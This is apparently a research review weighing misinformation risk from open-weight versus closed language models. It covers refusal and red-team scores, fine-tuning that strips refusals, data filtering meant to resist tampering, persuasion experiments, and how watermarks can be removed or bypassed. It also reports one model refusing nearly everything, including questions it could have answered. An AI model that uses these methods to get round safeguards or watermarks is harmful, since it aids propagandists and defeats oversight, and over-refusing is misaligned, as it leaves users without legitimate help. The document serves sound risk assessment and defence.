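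Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, although *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports exceptions. The open-weight models that fit on an ordinary computer are small, so a clinic that chooses one to protect patients' privacy may get a model that is worse at spotting a dangerous statement in patient notes.

*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study that used the brand and generic names of 550 common drugs, found that models did not reliably resist requests for medical misinformation even when they had the knowledge to recognise the requests as mistaken. A high score on a medical exam is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse to write a leaflet containing false medical claims.

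### Politics and prejudice

The earliest broad comparison outside medicine gives little support to the idea that closed models are safer. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked ten models to write news articles supporting 20 false stories, such as the claim that Ukraine hosts secret American biological weapons laboratories. Each model wrote six articles per story, for a total of 1,200. Team members rated the articles from seven of the models.

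Falcon, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, was the most resistant of the seven. It refused 35 of 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 more articles. ChatGPT refused 3 requests and added 12 disclaimers. The other five models did neither. Vykopal and colleagues judged two of those five the most dangerous because they wrote convincing articles with new arguments. One was Vicuna, an open-weight model, and the other was the largest version of GPT-3, which was closed.

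Llama 2 came out while Vykopal and colleagues were running their study, so they used GPT-4 rather than people to grade its articles. GPT-4 counted 42 refusals and 24 disclaimers among 120 answers, far more resistance than Menz and colleagues met in the same month with the same size of model. Part of the gap may be a grading error, since GPT-4 counted 52 disclaimers in Falcon's articles where people had found 11. The topics also differed. Vykopal and colleagues included several famous conspiracy theories, which models disputed more often than false stories of regional interest.

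Across the three versions of GPT-3, larger models were more dangerous because their articles read more like news and contained more arguments for the false story. Omar and colleagues found nearly the opposite in medicine, where larger models accepted fewer planted errors. Both results make sense if more capable models make fewer mistakes but also write more convincing falsehoods on request.

In *Open to misuse?*, Giannaccini and Kleineidam tested three small open-weight models without any host's filters. The study was for Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that supports democratic institutions. They loaded the models from Hugging Face and ran them on a rented online service, which took only basic coding skills, and gave each one a handful of prompts for racist or conspiratorial content. Zephyr and Dolly, both released in 2023, reliably produced it, though Dolly's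 writing was poor. A small version of Falcon avoided the tasks or repeated the prompts, and its answers were so confused that it is hard to tell whether it was refusing or incapable. The study included no closed model for comparison.

*The Safety Divide*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models and used two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, for comparison. Researchers sent each open-weight model ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, antisemitic stereotypes and instructions on explosives and firearms. Software scored each answer for refusals, attempts to sidestep the rules and harmful content, and combined the three into a mark out of 100.

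GPT-4o scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 75. Excluding OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models ranged from 57 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored higher than GPT-5. ADL left gpt-oss-20b, which scored 99, out of most of its results because it had refused almost everything, including questions that a better model could have answered while correcting the prejudice in them.

The marking scheme explains some of these odd results. The software looked for phrases typical of refusals and for words such as "kill" and "racist", so an answer that explained why a stereotype is racist could count as harmful. People reviewed some of the answers, but ADL concedes that some may still be misclassified. ADL also suggests that GPT-5 lost marks because OpenAI had designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. The models are also not well matched. Many of the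 open-weight ones were small enough to run on a personal computer, so the test compares small models with large ones as much as it compares open models with closed ones.

Refusal rates among more recent models still differ mainly by developer. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to respond to a claim with misleading rhetoric, by changing the subject, attacking the speaker or pointing to somebody else's wrongdoing. GPT-5.5 refused 53% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 each refused fewer than 1%. Kanke does not sort the models by openness, but DeepSeek is known for open-weight models and Grok 4.3 is closed.

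The 23,990 answers in Kanke's study are also the best evidence that refusals can depend more on wording than on truth. The set of 80 claims included 20 true ones and 20 false ones, and the models refused about 27% of requests about the true claims and 26% of those about the false ones. The stated purpose of a request mattered far more. GPT-5.5 refused every request that named a rhetorical trick and mentioned a political campaign, but none that presented the task as teaching. In the teaching cases, the models usually identified the trick as they used it, which makes the text less useful as propaganda. A test that records only refusals would miss this. Two other language models did all the scoring, and Kanke treats the finer distinctions as provisional until people have checked them.

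### The NATO centre's scores

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports tests of eight models, one of them uncensored, by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga. The testers sent prompts designed to defeat safeguards and measured the percentage that produced an answer violating policy. They scored misinformation separately from other kinds of harmful output.

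| Model | Weights | Misinformation (%) | Harmful (%) | Toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Closed | 5.75 | 0 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 17 | 0.25 | 14.77 |
| Grok-4-Fast | Closed | 34.25 | 3.75 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-Medium | Closed | 47.25 | 11.78 | 10.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 60.75 | 0.5 | 13.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 71.25 | 3.5 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 74.25 | 30.5 | 4.56 |
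| Uncensored model | Open | 80 | 74.5 | 10 |

For misinformation, closed models had the four lowest scores and open-weight models had three of the four highest. This is the clearest sign of a difference between the two groups in any of the tests. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, scored within three points of DeepSeek-R1, and scores varied much more among closed models, from under 6% to over 71%, than among open-weight ones. Knowing only that a model is closed is therefore not enough to predict its score.

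The report also breaks down the misinformation scores by subject for five of the models, which rank in nearly the same order on each subject. On climate change, Claude scored 5%, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 69%, DeepSeek-R1 72% and the uncensored model 76%. Healthcare scores were similar, with Gemini a point above DeepSeek-R1. Every model had the most violations on war and politics, and the highest rate was the uncensored model's 95% on war.

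A separate score for climate falsehoods is useful because related benchmarks measure other abilities. *CliME* (2025) uses 2,579 social media posts to examine how models interpret and respond to climate arguments. *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight* (2025) tests whether models can recognise climate claims that experts have labelled false or misleading, and finds that open models do substantially worse than closed ones. This result is more relevant to filters than to refusals. Someone who hosts an open-weight model and uses another one to screen its answers may let through climate falsehoods that a closed model would have caught.

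There are reasons to treat the NATO centre's figures as rough. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not give the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. They also list Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems, as a contributor without explaining what it did. Such a company benefits when models look vulnerable, though this does not make the scores wrong.

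The choice of attack also affects the results. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time, and the most effective kind of disguised request succeeded 48% of the time. The report does not give the number of each that went into a model's score. Its figures therefore can't be compared with those of Modi and colleagues, who found no compliance from ChatGPT or Claude in their test of consumer chatbots. The two teams also used different model versions, prompts and rules for what counted as compliance.

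### Whether safeguards against misinformation are weaker than others

Every model in the NATO centre's table scored higher for misinformation than for "harmful" content, a category that covers criminal planning, illegal weapons, hate speech, drugs and self-harm. For some models, the gap was large. Qwen3-235B produced misinformation in response to 61% of prompts and harmful content in response to 0.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 71% and 3.5%. These two models clearly had working safeguards, but the safeguards did not stop most of the misinformation.

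The uncensored model's scores suggest the same thing. Its score for harmful content was 44 points above the next highest, but its score for misinformation was less than six points above DeepSeek-R1's. If a standard model's refusals stop few falsehoods, removing those refusals does little to help someone who wants to produce falsehoods. This evidence is weak because the table does not include the original version of the uncensored model. The original may have had much stronger safeguards than DeepSeek-R1, or almost none, so measuring the effect of the alteration would require comparing the two versions.

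Developers' priorities could explain the pattern. For example, the filter that Meta released with Llama 3 has no category for misinformation. False claims are also harder to recognise than requests for help making a weapon.

But the test itself may explain part of the difference. Some categories may have had cleverer prompts than others, and the definition of misinformation may have been broader. The "toxic" column shows how hard the categories are to interpret. The uncensored model scored 10% there, below GPT-5 and less than half of Gemini's 21%. A model that never refuses should not score as less toxic than models that sometimes do, unless the score mainly reflects something else, such as writing style.

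ADL's results suggest the opposite. The open-weight models it tested produced harmful content in 14% of answers to a prompt for Holocaust denial, against 68% for a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers. ADL used only one prompt for each topic, but the difference is large. Holocaust denial is notorious and hateful as well as false, so developers have several reasons to train against it. Llama 2 refused to blame vaccines for autism but would blame sunscreen for cancer, which fits this explanation. Safeguards seem to work reasonably well against falsehoods that developers anticipated, and much less well against others.

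Stronger protection against misinformation is possible. Claude-4-Sonnet scored under 6% in the NATO centre's test, and Claude models have refused most or all requests in each of the Australian health studies since 2023. Anthropic has not released the weights of these models, so the tests cannot measure how long such refusals would last in a downloaded copy.

### From compliance to harm

A compliance rate measures how often a model does what a tester asks. It is a fair guide to how much trouble a user will have, but small differences matter less than they appear to. Menz and colleagues point out that anyone can overcome a refusal rate of one in ten by sending the request again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user would need an average of about 17 attempts per falsehood with a model that complies 5.75% of the time, and between one and two with a model that complies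 74.25% of the time. A user running a private copy can make all of those attempts unobserved.

None of the tests sampled real users, so the rate does not measure how many people make such requests. Even a model that always complies does no damage if nobody makes them. The disinformation tools in OpenAI's GPT Store are evidence that some people do, but the University of South Australia does not report how many patients consulted those tools.

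Vykopal and colleagues estimated that generating all 1,200 of their articles with ChatGPT would cost about $10, so the price of text is unlikely to hold a propagandist back. But an article still needs a website or an account with followers before many people see it, and a model does not supply either. The scores do not measure this reach, which limits their use for estimating a release's marginal risk.

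The tests also do not measure whether readers believe the misinformation. Graders in the health studies checked whether a post made a false claim without a correction, and Vykopal and colleagues checked whether an article looked like news. Menz and colleagues collected 113 posts about sunscreen and the alkaline diet in less than two hours of chatbot time, but they did not test whether reading one would lead anyone to stop using sunscreen or stop chemotherapy.

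## Experiments on removing safeguards and making them harder to remove

Most tests comparing open and closed models used unaltered weights, but anyone who downloads a model can change it. Casper and colleagues report that third parties have already published thousands of versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Researchers have responded by trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them by training or editing the model. The most durable method so far is to keep a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. This probably offers little protection against misinformation, because writing a convincing falsehood takes mainly general writing skill and common facts.

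### Why trained refusals can be undone

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, before its developer trains it to refuse requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves its underlying abilities largely in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites work that describes this kind of training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. For example, a model that refuses to write a blog post claiming that sunscreen causes cancer can still write blog posts and still has what it learned about sunscreen. Someone with the weights only has to remove the tendency to refuse, which takes far less training than teaching a model to write.

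Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy refused almost nothing but kept its abilities on general benchmarks, including one of difficult science questions.

Many other researchers have done the same to other models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, citing nine works. In a November 2025 update, they report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to suppress harmful knowledge in a finished model.

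### Defences added to a finished model

Developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to settle such disagreements by testing 21 open-weight models, each with up to about eight billion weights, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

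The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded models that complied with everything but were too damaged to be useful. One model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18% when the attack aimed only at compliance.

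Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A few trials with larger models gave similar results, and a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more compliant. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own paperwork could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

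Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a full-strength attack raised it above 0.8. Defences like this may stop a half-hearted attempt, but they do much less against someone who keeps trying.

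Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A practical defence can therefore only make tampering harder.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

One way to make misuse harder is to leave no hidden knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this using harmless stand-ins for biology that could be relevant to weapons. It measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions and a version that scored each answer without showing the others.

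Their filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more matches. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

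The team then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, but much worse on the stand-in questions.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge that had been filtered out of the models' training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled a leading defence added after training.

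O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the stand-in documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Real weapons material would probably be even harder to assemble.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with the question. Another defence, circuit-breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Adding it to a filtered model largely prevented the model from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model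 and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would protect better than leaving information out. They had Claude rewrite existing documents on the stand-in topics with mistakes added, and mixed these into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the stand-in test. The team suspects that the models learned enough about the subject from the documents to guess the answers, but didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

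A year later, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the main result using the same published models. After a change that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model learned the attackers' training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. The runs lasted only 293 steps, so they do not show how the models would compare after 10,000. On questions outside the training set, the altered model still scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, though the margins of error overlap. The result nevertheless makes it doubtful that missing knowledge alone explains the filtered models' slow recovery.

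Other researchers are refining data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes the target subject with less harm to the model's other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, but the paper warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the subject, which makes the knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. Its experiments used medical knowledge and models of up to about one billion weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method would work on the most capable open-weight models.

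### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that cannot withdraw a model after release needs to know beforehand what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier safety reports on open-weight models usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests. A determined attacker would use an altered version, so OpenAI created and tested one.

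The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared the resulting models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

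On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned copy outscored human experts. The copy was still well below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models on some tests and level with them on others.

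OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small risk in biology, and the findings contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison may overstate gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because the team did not give those models equivalent training, and an attacker could have improved them too.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pre-training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores in a comparison with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The finding does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can still learn a subject well from half the usual data.

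The study did not measure misinformation. OpenAI's framework for severe risks covered biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the team considered self-improvement too far off to test. The worst case for misinformation would be much easier to estimate, because the copy that refused almost nothing had kept its general abilities, and an attacker who wanted false articles would hardly need the specialist training.

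### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

In October 2026, Moonshot used data removal on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its ability to write attack software before publishing the weights. The safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, had not stopped that model from trying to write such software when British and American government testers asked, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

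Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both included, using an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

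*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

The modest effect has two likely causes. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep that understanding. The Kimi announcement also describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch.

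Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro below that level. But these scores are for the model as released, and an attacker with suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

### Whether these defences would work against misinformation

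The experiments on removing refusals probably apply to misinformation with little change. Developers train a model to refuse to write a fake health article much as they train it to refuse other harmful requests, so the same tampering should remove both kinds of refusal. This is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues report a single score for all harmful requests, without a separate one for misinformation. There may also be fewer refusals to remove, since the uncensored model in the NATO centre's tests scored only slightly higher for misinformation than DeepSeek-R1.

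The effect of filtering is harder to judge because none of the filtering experiments measured whether a model became worse at writing false articles. Any conclusion has to come from related evidence, most of which is discouraging.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data, from general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result. Removing discussion of AI from the training data changed models' behavior only marginally beyond the effect of adding positive examples.

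Writing misinformation mostly resembles a general tendency. A false post about sunscreen needs a headline, a worried patient, a plausible doctor and some facts about skin. A model can learn to write these from honest journalism and fiction, and a developer could not remove that material without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

Requests for misinformation also usually include the false claim, which is the only thing a filter might have removed from the training data. For example, someone who wants an article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer will say so in the prompt. The filtered biology models could use a scientific abstract when given one, and a single false sentence is much easier to supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find dangerous information by searching may gain little from having a model repeat it. That reassurance doesn't apply to propaganda,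 because the user already has the claim and wants help with the writing.

Retraining a model to produce misinformation would also be cheaper than restoring its knowledge of biological weapons. An attacker would need scarce expert material to restore that knowledge, whereas a chatbot can generate false news articles very cheaply, as Vykopal and colleagues estimated.

Filtering training data might do more to prevent unintentional errors. A model trained on fewer claims that garlic prevents COVID-19 should be less likely to recommend garlic to someone who asks for advice. But it may also need to have been trained on the claim to correct a user who believes it. Researchers who filtered toxic text suggested something similar after finding that their models sometimes resisted harmful requests less well. Making a model more accurate in other ways avoids this problem. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro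 made false claims 8.3% of the time on a deliberately difficult test, down from 23.4% for K3. That improvement helps people who want accurate information, but it would not stop people from using the model to produce misinformation deliberately.

A developer would also have to decide what to remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques could serve censors, warns that simple filters can delete particular facts or historical events, and more sophisticated ones can remove whole viewpoints. A developer building a filter early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have had to judge claims about hydroxychloroquine before the trials had finished.

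Filtering could still help where a falsehood has to convince specialists. A model that knew very little virology might write a poor imitation of a virology paper, even if it could frighten the general public. But Casper and colleagues note that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics, and a developer is unlikely to remove all of medicine to prevent false claims about one vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could test whether filtering helps by training both to follow instructions, asking them for the same false article about a virus and having virologists compare the results.

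## Experiments on whether readers believe and recognise machine-written falsehoods

A false article does harm only if people read it and then believe it or pass it on. Controlled experiments on readers' reactions have mostly used political opinions and closed models. A conversation with a chatbot typically shifts people's agreement with a policy by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and a small open-weight model can come close to that with help. Readers also often mistake machine-written propaganda for human work. However, the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a propagandist has to attract without paying.

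### Belief in false statements

One of the few experiments that tested belief directly used GPT-3, an early closed model. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets on subjects such as climate change and vaccine safety, as described in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024). Either GPT-3 or a real Twitter user had written each tweet.

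Participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written, but they were good at spotting false ones. They recognised about 92% of the false tweets written by people and 89% of those written by GPT-3.

Other early studies had conflicting results on whether readers find machine-written or human-written falsehoods more believable. In one that Williams and colleagues cite, people trusted machine-written articles more than human disinformation, while in another they judged AI-written fake news less accurate. A conversation may have more effect than a single text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite work in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and other work in which they talked people out of them.

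### Conversations about politics

The largest experiments measured opinions on policy, which can't be marked as true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. The study, published in *Science*, covered 19 open and closed models and 707 issues. Its abstract reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000.

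On average, people who talked to a chatbot moved 9.4 points further towards its side than a control group did. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The messages alone therefore appear to have moved readers by about seven points, which is a better guide to the effect of a fake article or social media post. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

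The team also tried to make open-weight models more persuasive. Fine-tuning two versions of Llama 3.1 on successful conversations made no reliable difference, but using a second model to choose Llama's replies worked. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one after predicting how far each would shift the other person's opinion. This increased the average opinion shift from about 6 points to 9 for a version of Llama with eight billion weights. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the same effect, while the March 2025 version reached almost 12 points.

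The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. This makes it sound easier than it was. The team picked the replies with a customised copy of GPT-4o, which they had trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured the change of opinion. A propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI's servers would have to build a replacement from an open-weight model and find similar data. This is feasible for a well-funded group but probably not for one person with a laptop.

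The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It worked 27% better than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But models that made more factual claims also made more mistakes. The team checked the claims mostly with another language model and rated 81% of them accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by almost 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

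The errors do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. After the team controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. They also told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, and it persuaded people no better than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, if the quantity of apparent evidence matters more than its truth, a model that invents references, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the clinical tests, can produce as much of that evidence as a user wants.

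### Persuasion experiments in 2026

In 2026, Hackenburg and a partly different team compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for success. Most later returned for a second attempt, after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

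| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came largely from how fast it could write. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. Chatbots limited to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

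All the models in these contests were closed. An open-weight model on suitable hardware can also write 300 words faster than a debater, so it probably has some of the same advantage. The team did not test this. Speed would help less on a social network, where posts are short and few people stay for a six-turn argument.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven closed models. Conversations with chatbots increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted no more than a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may come from longer exposure. The researchers also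 measured opinions straight afterwards, when any effect is likely to be largest.

Telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so, which suggests that the 2025 finding depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, and it had produced the least misinformation in the NATO centre's tests. A model that produces relatively little misinformation can therefore still be very persuasive. No chatbot in that experiment refused to argue the side it was given, and safeguards against misinformation do little to prevent one-sided arguments made from true statements.

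### Whether readers recognise machine-written text

Williams and colleagues tested whether people could tell that election disinformation was machine-written. They showed each of 2,340 people in the UK text from one of 13 models, mixed with an equal amount of text by human writers. The material imitated a complete influence operation, with news articles, biographies for fake accounts, posts and replies. It concerned either an MP accused of misusing campaign funds or a false claim that the date of a local election had changed. Participants labelled each item as human-written or AI-written.

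Participants judged text from nine of the 13 models to be human-written more than half the time. Llama 3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, had the highest rate, at 62%, followed by Google's closed Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. On average, participants labelled these two models' text as human more often than they did human-written text. Williams and colleagues used a compressed copy of Llama 3 from Ollama, a model hub, because they expected many propagandists to run models locally. Several much smaller open-weight models were about as convincing as GPT-4.

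Llama 2 did worse because some of its answers were refusals, which participants easily recognised as machine text. Without the refusals, it would have been among the most convincing models. An uncensored version would presumably not produce them.

The models were less convincing on local matters. Ten of the 13 got their lowest scores on the false election date, which Williams and colleagues tested on Londoners, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers on it. Foreign influence operations have long struggled to sound local, and in 2024 language models had only partly solved that problem. Newer models in the study generally passed as human more often than older ones, so current models may do better.

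People on social media probably recognise less machine-written text than the participants did, because the participants knew that some of the items came from AI and saw 15 from the same model together, which makes repeated phrases easier to notice. Education made no significant difference to their success. Participants who mistook more AI text for human work also tended to mistake more human text for AI. If readers become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart, they may start to dismiss honest posts as well.

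### Automatic detection of false posts

Recognising a machine's style does not tell a reader whether a claim is false, and software has to treat the two as separate tasks. *Breaking Bad*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, used Gab AI, a chatbot on the lightly moderated social network Gab, to write persuasive posts containing misinformation about COVID-19. It then tested whether existing methods could identify the posts as misinformation.

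Language models consistently failed when asked for a verdict without any examples. Detection improved significantly when the researchers supplied carefully chosen examples and had the model reason step by step. The task was probably harder because the posts were short and gave the detector little context.

Someone who knows which claims are false has to choose those examples, and this is hardest early in an epidemic. Gab could also filter its own chatbot's answers, but when posts come from a private copy of an open-weight model, only the platforms where they appear can screen them.

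### Watermarks and labels

A developer can make a model's text easier to identify by adding a statistical watermark, a pattern that readers don't notice but a computer can test for. The model only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and separate software, the sampler, picks one. In a common type of watermark, the sampler uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely.

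The lists change at every step, so the text doesn't obviously overuse particular words. After "The capital of Australia is", the model will write "Canberra" even if the word is on the red list, because no other word is nearly as probable. When several words fit equally well, the sampler will usually pick a green one.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test calculates

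z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

which measures how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations. An article of 200 tokens with 140 green ones scores 5.7, and an unmarked article would do this by chance less than once in ten million times. A post of 30 tokens with the same proportion of green ones, 21, scores only 2.2. About one unmarked post in 47 would score that high, so a platform that checked a million human posts would wrongly flag about 21,000 of them.

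The sampler is part of the software that runs the model, not part of the weights. OpenAI therefore controls it for ChatGPT, but anyone who runs Llama at home can use a sampler without a watermark. A developer can also train the weights themselves to produce marked text. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove this mark by fine-tuning or editing the model, or get around it by changing how the model generates text.

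Metadata that records a text's origin is just as easy to leave out, and is easily lost when somebody pastes a paragraph into a post. Tse and colleagues conclude that labelling is unenforceable for open-weight models. They expect this to make disinformation harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise and for investigators to trace, and to make labelling rules harder for regulators to enforce.

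A watermark can still help identify text from closed models, which some propagandists use. But as long as people can generate unmarked text on their own computers, the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a human wrote something. If readers came to rely on watermarks, they might trust text from privately run models more than they do now.

### From the laboratory to public opinion

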